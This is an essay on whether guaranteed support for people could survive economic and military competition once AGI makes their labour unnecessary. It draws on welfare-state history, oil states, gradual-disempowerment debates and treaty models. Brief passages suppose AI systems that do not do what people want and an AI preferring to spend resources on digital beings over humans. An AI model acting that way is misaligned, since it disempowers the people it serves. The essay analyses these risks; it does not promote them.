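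Neither explanation would reassure Arden much. Rodrik studied trade, whereas the tax-competition model concerns capital. Ireland is very open to both and is one of the OECD's low spenders as a share of output, though the profits foreign companies book there inflate its output and make that share look smaller. And if voters want insurance because a foreign shock could put them out of work, that reason doesn't apply in Arden, where nobody has a job.

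### Whether social spending slows growth

A welfare state could keep its commitment to protecting people and still fall behind its rivals economically. The economic historian Peter Lindert tested for this in *Growing Public* (2004). He collected figures on social spending back to 1880, which Our World in Data's *Data update* combines with OECD data in a long-run series. He compared spending with economic performance in rich countries from 1880 to 1930 and from the 1960s to the 1990s. Because rich countries can afford to spend more, and recessions raise spending as a share of output, he estimated the causes and effects of spending together. He found no clear loss of output from social spending.

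Lindert called this the "free lunch puzzle" and explained it by how high-spending countries tax and spend. They tend to rely on broad taxes on consumption and labour and tax capital fairly lightly. Much of their spending also makes people more productive, for example by improving their health or providing childcare that lets mothers return to work. In his view, the damage that economists expect from high benefits comes from badly designed policies that real welfare states mostly avoid.

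Andreas Bergh and Magnus Henrekson, however, reviewed the research in 2011 and concluded that, among rich countries, a government larger by ten percentage points of output goes with annual growth that is half a point to one point lower. They think the Nordic countries have offset much of this with free trade, secure property rights and other policies that favour growth. Their figures cover all government activity, not just benefits, and a correlation does not prove that spending slowed growth. If the same range applied to Arden's 5% of output, its annual growth would be 0.25 to 0.5 points lower. Under proportional upkeep, Arden's size relative to Brack's would halve every 140 to 280 years.

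Lindert's data could easily fail to show a penalty of that size. Growth that is a quarter of a percentage point a year slower leaves an economy about 12% smaller after fifty years, and wars, oil prices and the quality of government make economies diverge by far more than that. His result is good evidence against a large penalty, but it cannot rule out a small one that would matter over centuries.

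### England's Old Poor Law

England supported its poor while it was becoming the leading industrial power. From the reign of Elizabeth I, each parish had to tax property to relieve its own poor. By Lindert's estimates, this cost about 1% of national income in the mid-eighteenth century, about 2% by 1800, and just under 3% at its peak around 1820. Roughly one person in nine received relief in 1802–03. Few other countries spent nearly as much on their poor, and England still won its long war with France and industrialised first.

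Relief may have contributed to that success, though England also had coal, colonies and a strong navy. The historian Peter Solar argued that people who could count on relief in hard times had less need to keep a small plot of land, and so could more easily work for wages. George Boyer showed that farmers in grain-growing districts used relief to keep labourers in the parish over the winter, when there was little work, so that they would be there for the harvest. Many people on relief were therefore not dependents in the sense used here, because the farmers would need them again by summer.

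Parliament cut the system back in 1834 with a law that aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help, under conditions harsh enough to deter them. Spending on relief fell by about a third within three years. Domestic complaints about relief drove the reform more than foreign competition did. The commission behind the reform claimed that relief made labourers idle and encouraged them to have children they could not support, and the ratepayers who funded it resented its cost. Lindert also stresses that Parliament had extended the vote in 1832 to more of the property owners who paid for relief, but not to the poor who received it.

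If relief had been holding England back, the parishes that cut it most should have gained the most. Gregory Clark and Marianne Page compared parishes before and after the reform and found no sign of the damage that economists of the time had blamed on relief. England gave up much of its charter while it was ahead of its rivals, even though the charter was doing little harm. If Arden's dependents lost the vote, the owners who paid for their upkeep could repeal the charter in the same way, even without pressure from Brack.

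### From mass armies to machines

For much of history, military competition eliminated whole types of political organisation. Medieval Europe had city-states and leagues of trading cities as well as kingdoms. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that the sovereign territorial state had a competitive advantage over these alternatives. Reforms such as common weights and measures improved its economy, and this improvement accompanied a greater capacity for war.

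Technology affects which institutions have the advantage. *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2024) examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others have to adopt it or eventually lose their resources to that group.

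*Technological Change and the International System* (2021), a study of two hundred years of history, supports part of this. It found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among states, and that government policies to speed adoption are related to worries about foreign rivals. Competition would therefore probably make people unnecessary sooner, because each government would hurry to build automated factories and armies before its rivals. But Arden could copy all of Brack's machines and still keep its charter and pay its people, so Dafoe's mechanism threatens the charter only to the extent that upkeep leaves Arden with fewer machines.

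Over the past two centuries, military competition has often made states more protective of their people. When Britain recruited soldiers for the Boer War, it found many volunteers too unhealthy to serve. The resulting alarm helped bring in school meals in 1906 and medical inspections for schoolchildren in 1907. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War taxed the rich much more heavily afterwards. They attribute this to a widespread feeling that the wealthy should also make sacrifices. Herbert Obinger and Klaus Petersen found that Western countries hit harder by the world wars spent more on welfare after them.

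The threat of war sometimes encouraged welfare spending after 1945 too. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), a conference paper, democracies with strong allies that came under military pressure cut taxes at first, shifted public spending towards social programmes, and raised taxes in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes at once but failed to build lasting tax systems. An ally's protection may therefore have allowed democracies to spend more on their people. Obinger and Carina Schmitt found that rivalry between the Western and communist blocs also encouraged welfare spending, since each side wanted to show that its people lived better.

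Much of this pressure depended on states needing many soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They concluded that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century by letting governments move and supply huge forces, and that accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and France and Germany later stopped calling up conscripts too.

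Public social spending is higher now than it was when most of these countries had conscription, even though their armies have shrunk. So the need for soldiers may have helped create the welfare state, but it did not sustain welfare spending in the late twentieth century. A programme that begins as preparation for war can gain other supporters, such as pensioners who vote and younger people who expect to benefit from it when they are old.

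Governments may now have to choose more often between spending on welfare and spending on defence. In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5% of output by 2035. For many, that is an increase of two or three percentage points, which is small next to the roughly 20% of output spent on social benefits but hard to fund in a single budget. Finland, which has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, has so far combined conscription with the EU's highest spending on social benefits as a share of output. It joined NATO in 2023, so it no longer has to rely on its own army alone.

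### A world where few states die

The survival of Finland, France and Denmark is only limited evidence that welfare states can withstand competition, because weak states now seldom disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 ceased to exist, most by force, but hardly any died violently after 1945. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is a rare exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition of other states restored it within months.

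Very small states survive too. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and a seat at the United Nations. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868. Neither could win a war against any larger neighbour, so their survival is no evidence of whether their institutions are competitive. Welfare states that have survived since 1945 may have done so because they were strong, or because almost nobody was trying to conquer them, so their survival is also weak evidence.

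The few large states that did collapse do not show that protection is a fatal handicap. The Soviet Union guaranteed its citizens work, housing and medical care, and it broke up in 1991. East Germany made similar promises and joined West Germany in 1990. But their planned economies would have been inefficient even without these guarantees, and West Germany was itself one of the most generous welfare states in the world.

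Even if conquest rarely eliminates states, they can still shrink relative to faster-growing rivals. The rich countries' share of world output has fallen since 2000 because China, India and other poorer countries have grown faster. Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting existing technology, so this decline does not show that social spending slowed growth in the rich ones. Governments also copy one another's policies, as they have done in cutting taxes on profits, and a charter to protect people could disappear in the same way if institutions copied rivals that lacked one.

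The rarity of conquest also depends on conditions that AGI could change. Nuclear weapons, alliances and a widely shared rule against seizing territory have made conquest less attractive. An occupier also has to control a hostile population and usually wants it to work. Machines could do both the policing and the work, which would reduce these difficulties. Selection among states through conquest could then become strong again just as states stopped needing their people.

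### What depended on people working

Real welfare states spend a share of output several times Arden's and have remained rich. But Lindert's explanation of how they do both depends partly on benefits that make people more productive. If nobody's work adds to output, keeping people healthy brings the treasury no extra revenue, and everything spent on supporting them is a net cost.

Spending on the old is a better guide, because the state seldom gets any further work from them. Pensions are the largest part of social spending, averaging 7.7% of output in OECD countries, according to Healthcare Business International's *Covid led to massive boost in social spending*. That is more than Arden's whole bill, and rich countries have paid it for decades without obvious ruin. But pensioners, like GM's retirees, have already given something in return, and they vote in large numbers. Arden's people could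 still use their votes to protect their support, as long as votes controlled the machines. But after a generation or two, none of them could cite past work as a reason to be supported.

In the United States, much private social spending consists of health insurance and pensions that come with a job. If the jobs disappeared, most of that support would too, and the government would have to replace it just as it lost its tax revenue from wages.

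The loss of that revenue may be the largest difference from the present. Arden has no earnings to tax, and a tax on dependents' spending mostly takes back what the state has just given them. A 20% sales tax on the €10,000 guarantee would return about €1,667 to the treasury but leave each person with goods worth only €8,333. A head tax would have the same problem.

Arden's total output would not shrink, because the income that used to go to workers would go to the owners of machines and land. A 5% tax on all that income would cover the charter. But the owners of machines can build the next data centre in Brack, so Arden would face the problem that Zodrow and Mieszkowski describe. Taxes on work and consumption have let real governments avoid the worst of that problem, but Arden would not have those taxes. The link between falling profit taxes and rising social spending since the 1980s is therefore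 a poor guide to what would happen in Arden.

A tax on land would avoid this problem, since nobody can move land abroad. In the earlier example, land rents made up 5% of Arden's output, so the government would have to take all of them to pay for the charter. If rents rose to half of output, a 10% tax on them would be enough. Some states already fund themselves from a resource that cannot be moved abroad, such as oil fields, and hardly need to tax their people.

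## States whose revenue does not depend on their people

An oil state is a useful test for Arden because its government can pay for a charter without taxing wages or mobile capital. If such a government still leaves its people poor, competition for investment cannot be the reason.

Some writers on AI expect charters to be abandoned for another reason: a government that no longer needs its people loses nothing by dropping its charter.

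### How a charter could fail from within

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed protects people more than anything they do deliberately, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. AI would remove that need, and people would also lose much of their deliberate influence, since a strike, for example, achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers.

The next step in the argument is that firms and states that resist replacing people lose ground to competitors that replace them, as Hendrycks also expects. Arden could automate every ministry and still pay its dependents, but the people it replaces also guard the charter, because a clerk can refuse to stop a payment and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Once machines do both jobs, a government that wants to drop the charter needs almost no one's cooperation.

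Kulveit and colleagues think the safeguards could weaken together, so that none makes up for another's failure. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Repairs can also create new problems. If the state replaces lost wages with benefits, people who used to fund the state come to depend on it, and it gains power over them.

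Culture may not protect people either. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas have tended to lose out to other communities, which limited the spread of those ideas. But machines could keep spreading the idea that people are a waste of resources, however much it harmed people. All of this could happen without a plot if each firm and ministry followed its own incentives.

Suppose that before AGI, human work produced €12 trillion of Arden's output and the government took 40% of that in tax. Suppose also that repealing the charter would save the treasury €1 trillion but make people so ill, badly schooled and rebellious that they produced a quarter less. The treasury would then lose €1.2 trillion in tax, more than it saved. After AGI, repeal would save the same €1 trillion without losing any tax on human work. Rulers might still keep the charter, but they would need a reason other than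 tax revenue.

### AI revenue and oil revenue

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Both require enormous capital to exploit, are controlled by a few companies and states, and can bring in money without the work of most of the population. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its revenue this way a *rentier state*. Drago and Laine argue that its government has little reason to invest in people beyond what is needed to export the oil.

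They use this to answer the common claim that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but the school also needs someone with a reason to fund it.

Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three-quarters of the people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. The example is weaker than it sounds, because unmined minerals bring in no revenue and decades of war may also help explain the poverty.

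They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI does not run out and keeps improving. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, since its oil will run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, far more than company taxes provide in the average OECD country. But Norway looks after its people very well, so a high share of revenue from oil does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

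Drago and Laine accept that laws and habits can resist incentives for a long time, but doubt that they can do so forever. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who, as they summarize him, argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, whereas industrial states came to need educated workers and prosperous consumers. If Morris is right, Arden's charter might last a few generations after the conditions that produced it are gone, and then disappear.

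### Oil and democracy

In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than their other characteristics would predict. He thought this was partly because a government with oil money can spend freely on its supporters and police, and can tax lightly, so people demand less of it.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons between countries can mislead, because weak institutions might have caused both a country's dictatorship and its dependence on oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight of the 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals and to advance in nineteen. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded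 that resource wealth does not promote authoritarian rule and may even favour democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found two problems. Countries produced very little oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

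The other problem was the lack of a comparison group. The oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without much oil became much more democratic. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups moved to democracy at almost the same rate. Andersen and Ross found that after 1980, countries producing less than $100 of oil per person moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of the others. With the dividing line at $500, countries below it did so at five times the rate of those above it.

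Their reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the effect is not large. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

It also matters who receives the money. Oil did no visible damage to democracy while foreign companies took most of the profits. If AI companies keep most of their profits, Arden's government will not depend on AI revenue the way Saudi Arabia's depends on oil revenue, though the companies might then be powerful enough to stop it from taxing them.

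Andersen and Ross also note that, in other studies, oil keeps dictatorships in power but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Arden has a parliament and a charter before the money arrives, so the research is a weaker warning for Arden than for a dictatorship whose people hope for a charter. Democracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a state supports its people, because some oil monarchies support their citizens generously without letting them choose the government.

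### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares two countries that had similar resource income per person. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had one autocratic ruler from that decade until after 2010.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995 to 2014 | Just over $8,000 a year | Just over $8,000 a year |
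| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| The same, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Equatorial Guinea could easily have afforded to do better for its people. Giving each person the World Bank's extreme-poverty minimum of $1,095 a year would have taken about a seventh of the country's resource income, ignoring differences in prices. No foreign rival forced the government to choose between funding clinics and surviving. President Teodoro Obiang and a small circle around him kept the money. The government neglected its people without any pressure from competition, though this was not strictly abandonment, because Equatorial Guinea had no charter to abandon.

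Oman might have gone the same way. After the country struck oil in the 1960s, Sultan Said spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He believed that schooling bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

Marxist rebels in Oman's southern region of Dhofar set out to overthrow the monarchy anyway, and a second group began organising in the north. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The number of pupils in school rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 in three years. Growing oil revenue let Qaboos pay for this and also spend more on the army, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

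Eibl and Hertog then tested the pattern on countries around the world. They compared oil-rich states that faced an organised movement to take over the central government with estimates of how those states would have developed without one. Over the fifteen years after such a movement appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated, and access to health care became more equal. Separatist movements brought no consistent improvement, probably because better public services do not satisfy people who want their own country. Revolutionary movements in states without oil, which had less money to buy people off, brought no consistent improvement either.

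The evidence is limited because revolutionary movements do not appear at random, and in Oman, British advisers had been pressing for schools and hospitals for years. The result also holds only for left-wing movements, which tend to demand what welfare provides.

If rulers support their people because they fear overthrow, a smaller risk is enough to make richer rulers pay. Suppose Arden's rulers control its whole investable surplus of €5 trillion a year. If they honour the charter, they spend €1 trillion on upkeep and keep €4 trillion. If they repeal it, they keep all €5 trillion unless the people overthrow them, in which case they get nothing. They do better by paying if the risk of overthrow is above 20%. If the surplus grew tenfold and upkeep stayed the same, they would keep €49 trillion out of €50 trillion by paying, and any risk above 2% would be enough. Growth therefore makes it easier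 for weak and disorganised dependents to obtain support, as long as revolt remains possible.

Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but handing over a small share can trigger it. Paying people directly prevented conflict better than paying local governments.

Drago and Laine do not think fear of revolt would protect people after AGI. Rulers would still gain by cutting support, so they might go back to repression once the danger passed. Advanced AI could also detect a conspiracy early, and cheap drones could defeat an uprising.

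Oman's record counts against the first of these objections. The left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the end of the 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services for decades. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally round. But revolt remained possible in Oman, and when protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new government jobs. The objection about surveillance and drones is harder to answer, because no past government has been entirely safe from its people.

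### Institutions older than the money

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with competent officials and working courts, when it found oil in 1969. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Venezuela was a major oil exporter decades before it became a lasting democracy in 1958, and that democracy later gave way to authoritarian rule. Two countries are weak evidence, but they fit the finding that institutions do better when they are in place before the oil is found.

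Norway saves its oil money in a fund that Drago and Laine put at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. The government aims to spend only the fund's expected return, which it estimates at 3% a year, or about $9,000 a person on those figures. That is close to Arden's €10,000, but the money goes into the general budget instead of being paid out as an income, and most of the budget still comes from people and firms outside the oil industry. Norway shows that a democracy can resist the temptation of easy revenue while it still needs its people to work.

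Alaska shows that a promise written into a constitution can hold better than one made in ordinary law. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required it to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund and has forbidden it to spend the principal. The yearly dividend that residents receive from the fund's earnings rests only on ordinary law. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto a year later. The principal stayed intact, but by 2025 the dividend was only $1,000, slightly less than the extreme-poverty minimum.

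Alaska's government cut the dividend when it was short of money, and the main alternative was to bring back the income tax that the state had abolished in 1980. Nobody in Alaska blamed a rival state. Alaskans could have voted out the politicians who cut the dividend, but they also disliked taxes. Arden might have to choose between cutting the guarantee and taxing the owners of machines, who would probably lobby much harder than Alaska's taxpayers.

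### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies give their citizens free schooling and health care, help with housing and, in many cases, a government job. But in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work in private firms and get far less from the state. A migrant who loses a job can usually be sent home.

The Gulf states fit poorly with the theory that being useful is what protects people. Their economies would stop without migrants, but employers can replace any individual migrant from a huge pool of workers abroad. Citizens are much less necessary to production, but they have membership, a permanent right to stay and the ability to make trouble for the ruling families.

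Arden's dependents are more like the citizens, which is encouraging. But Arden's government could shrink the group it counts as members. It might keep paying existing citizens in full while excluding immigrants, or children born after a certain date. The charter would remain in force but cover fewer and fewer people. The German guarantee is harder to narrow this way because it also covers foreigners.

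Even citizens can face cuts when state revenue falls. After oil prices collapsed in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15% and stopped paying state employees a cost-of-living allowance.

### Whether owning capital would protect people

The main published critique of Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by Tom Davidson. He agrees that wages would disappear, but points out that people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If the AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners.

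He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would lose power against their will, since honest AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on AI systems that do not do what people want or end with a small group in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than those outcomes.

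The second of those outcomes would itself be bad for Arden's dependents. Davidson accepts that a state has less incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no value, and that power could pass to officials, executives and owners of capital. Much of his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether this elite would eventually lose power too, which matters less to people whose support the elite has already cut off.

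Kulveit answered that shares and benefits are only worth something while a state enforces them, so people would have to rely on the state more than they do now. He compared people who own AI on paper to the British king. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he can no longer spend them as he likes. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him. On that reading, formal rights last until somebody with enough force wants to remove them, and in Arden the government would have that force.

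Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does today, since property already depends on it completely. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a person who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. This is a good answer because wages give people a second source of support, while in Arden a single government decision could take away everything they live on.

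Davidson also suggested reducing this dependence by taxing AI once to give everyone a sum of money, then requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. For Arden this would cost €25 trillion, the same as an endowment like Hershey's would. That is about €250,000 per person, roughly what Norway's fund already holds for each Norwegian. The government would no longer vote on payments every year, although it could still seize the investments.

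Another participant in the discussion thought some AI owners would rather spend their money on digital beings they considered better than people, much as Soares expects of an AI. Somebody could also abuse a charter that set no limit on numbers by creating a vast population of cheap beings who legally counted as human. Davidson thought a limit on births would keep the cost of upkeep low. Without a limit, that cost would grow with the population.

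He considers the whole problem less urgent than a sudden seizure of power, because people could watch a gradual change and respond with better knowledge and better AI. This is reasonable for those who expect to keep some influence. But Arden's people have the most bargaining power while the country still needs them, and they may have none left by the time anyone has proved that the government no longer has to listen to them.

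### The people an oil state still needs

Every oil state so far has needed some of its people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace. If a dictatorship needs 2% of its population for this work, and each of these people supports three relatives, it has to keep about 8% of the country reasonably content. Many of the soldiers will also have friends among the other 92%, which is one reason they may refuse an order to shoot. Eibl and Hertog count desertion by the security forces among the main risks of repression.

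Full automation could reduce that 2% to the few people who control the machines. Soldiers may desert or refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives, but an AI system that obeyed its owners would not. Oil states may therefore give too favourable a picture of what governments would do after AGI, even though they include governments as bad as Equatorial Guinea's. The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect, because Arden would start with a parliament, courts and far more money per person than Oman had in 1970.

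Arden could keep some of the old protection by dividing control of its machines. If the courts had authority over the systems that pay the guarantee, and the police machines needed approval from a separately elected body before acting against a crowd, a government that wanted to end the charter would again need other people's consent.

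## Agreements among rivals

Courts and separately controlled police machines might stop Arden's own government from dropping the charter, but they would do nothing about Brack. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks what could stop competition from leading to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the spread of farming was an earlier case of this. Early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory.

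Assadi names three conditions that could stop such a process. A world government could ban whatever gives its users an unwelcome advantage, rivals could agree among themselves not to do it, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its neighbours. He finds it hard to see what else would work. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that rivals then fail to coordinate, and a 50% chance that, if both fail, defence gains no strong advantage. If an unchosen future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, that person should put its probability at 21% or more.

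That condition is stricter than necessary for a charter that takes few resources to maintain. In the growth equations, a modest fixed upkeep left Arden at 80% of Brack's size without a treaty or any special defences. But those equations assumed that growth continued and that Brack never attacked. Assadi warns that people today may underrate competition because they live far above subsistence and because technology changes too fast for selection to take full effect, and these conditions may not last.

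An agreement doesn't always need a government to enforce it. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, numbered the fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everybody got a turn at the best spots. The fishers policed the system themselves, which was probably easy because anyone who tried to take another boat's spot would meet that boat there.

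### When a bargain holds

Suppose the governments of Arden and Brack agree to support their people, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, each gets 1, because they spend the savings competing with each other and neither gains an advantage. If only one breaks it, that government gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year, each government does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does.

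That can change if they expect to meet again and each threatens to stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the bargain for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Rivals can sustain an agreement if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where δ is the weight each places on the next round's payoff relative to the current one, T is the payoff for cheating, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual breakdown.

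The weight δ depends on both patience and the chance that the rivalry will stay open. If Brack's rulers care about next year 95% as much as this year, but think there is only an even chance that the rivalry will still be open by then, δ is 0.475 and they cheat. Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If Arden needs three years to notice, Brack collects 5 three times, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.79.

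Arden would also break its charter if it answered Brack's cheating by no longer feeding its own people. It needs to threaten a punishment that falls on Brack, such as being shut out of a market.

Patience can also make agreements harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states that care more about the future find agreements easier to enforce but have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time.

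### Why rivals stay armed

An arms treaty could save two rival states money that they could spend on their people. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) modelled two states that choose in every period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter the other side and give a state more influence over whatever the two are disputing. Both states would gain from a mutual limit on arms, but they can lower it only until exceeding it and attacking becomes the better choice. Fearon calls this restriction the "war constraint".

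A much simpler calculation than his shows the effect. Suppose each state's future is worth 100 to its rulers before they pay for arms, and a treaty lets each side keep arms costing a. A state can break the treaty by secretly raising its arms spending to b, and it then wins with probability b/(a + b), the contest function from earlier with m = 1. The winner takes both economies, together worth 150 after the damage, and the loser gets nothing. With the best choice of b, attacking is worth (√150 − √a)² after arms spending.

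| Arms each side may keep | Value of peace | Value of the best surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 127 |
| 4 | 96 | 105 |
| 6.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 9 | 91 | 86 |

The two can therefore disarm only to 6.7. Part of that burden comes from a feedback that Fearon identifies, in which arms bought for deterrence make peace less valuable, so the sides need still more arms to deter attack. If peace were worth 100 regardless of what they spent, a limit of about 5 would be enough.

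The spoils matter even more. If war destroyed so much that the winner got only 120, each side could cut its arms to about 1, and with spoils of 100 or less they could disarm completely. Machines that captured factories intact would raise the level of arms each side had to keep. But better offence does not always leave states worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states do best under a strong defensive advantage, but that their welfare falls and then rises as offence improves, so a middling offensive advantage can be worse for them than a large one.

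### The match treaty of 1906

Matches made with white phosphorus would strike on any surface, but the phosphorus rotted the jaws of some of the workers who made them. By 1898 manufacturers had a safer substitute, but a country that banned white phosphorus matches on its own might lose business to countries that still allowed them.

Zandvliet (2019), in *Trade, investment and labour*, quotes British wool manufacturers who warned as early as 1831 that limiting working hours would help their foreign competitors. In the 1850s, the reformer Daniel Legrand concluded that only an international labour law could help workers without upsetting the balance between countries' industries. He was partly wrong because, as Zandvliet notes, governments passed their first labour laws on their own, for humanitarian reasons, and such laws spread from 1880 to 1913 while trade was getting cheaper. International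 agreement mattered more once reformers turned to less shocking abuses.

In 1905 delegates from fourteen states met in Bern to discuss white phosphorus and women's night work. In Hansard (1905), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the MP Charles Dilke said that Germany, France and most of the others had accepted a phosphorus ban on condition that everyone agreed to it, including Japan. Japan exported large numbers of cheap matches, mostly to other parts of Asia. The British delegates abstained.

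Requiring every state to agree can prevent a treaty from taking effect. If each of fourteen states independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all of them agree only 23% of the time. The September 1906 convention against white phosphorus matches did not include this requirement, and Germany, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed it without Japan. Denmark, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands had already banned or stopped making these matches, so they gave up little by signing.

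The convention's short text, printed in the UK Government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909), required members to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Members also had to send one another their laws on the subject and reports on how they applied them. There were no inspectors or fines. A member could leave after five years, with a year's notice.

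The ban on imports provided much of the enforcement that inspectors might have. A match factory in Denmark did not have to fear cheap Japanese matches in Copenhagen, because no shop there could sell them. It could still lose customers in countries outside the treaty, but each new member made that market smaller. Suppose a factory outside the treaty sells 100 crates abroad and earns 10 on each with white phosphorus, or 8 with the substitute. White phosphorus earns it more only if members would buy fewer than 20 of those crates. The factory could also run two production lines, making safe matches for members and dangerous ones for everybody else. That would protect the members' own workers but not all of the workers in the factory.

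Britain stayed out at first. According to Hansard (1906), the home secretary, Herbert Gladstone, told the Commons that the government's reasons were too long to give in an answer and promised to publish them. Two years later Parliament passed its own ban, and in December 1908 Britain joined for the United Kingdom but not its colonies. The United States never joined, but in 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches heavily enough to end their production.

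The convention took effect on 1 January 1912, and Canada joined in 1914, Austria in 1921, Belgium in 1922 and China in December 1923, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that ten countries had ratified it by the First World War, and that thirteen more, including India and Japan, followed after an international labour conference recommended it in 1919. The ban had therefore been in force for at least seven years before Japan joined.

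This is encouraging for agreements on protection, but the protection cost members little. None had to give up 5% of its output, and the protected workers kept making matches.

### A floor under profit taxes

The global minimum tax involves sums closer to Arden's. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed in principle that multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. The tax is an attempt to solve the problem in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model.

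Suppose a French company reports €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The company pays the haven €5 million, and France can collect another €10 million to bring the total to 15%. If the haven raises its rate to 15%, the company still pays €15 million, but the haven keeps all of it. The low rate no longer attracts this company, and by keeping it the haven gives up €10 million a year that France can collect instead.

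A company could try to escape the tax by moving its headquarters to a country outside the agreement. The rules then let other members where the company has subsidiaries collect the missing tax, so a haven cannot shelter the company simply by refusing to join. Several low-tax places responded by introducing taxes of their own. Bermuda, which had long not taxed company profits, introduced a 15% tax on those of large multinationals from 2025, and the United Arab Emirates brought in a 15% top-up tax the same year.

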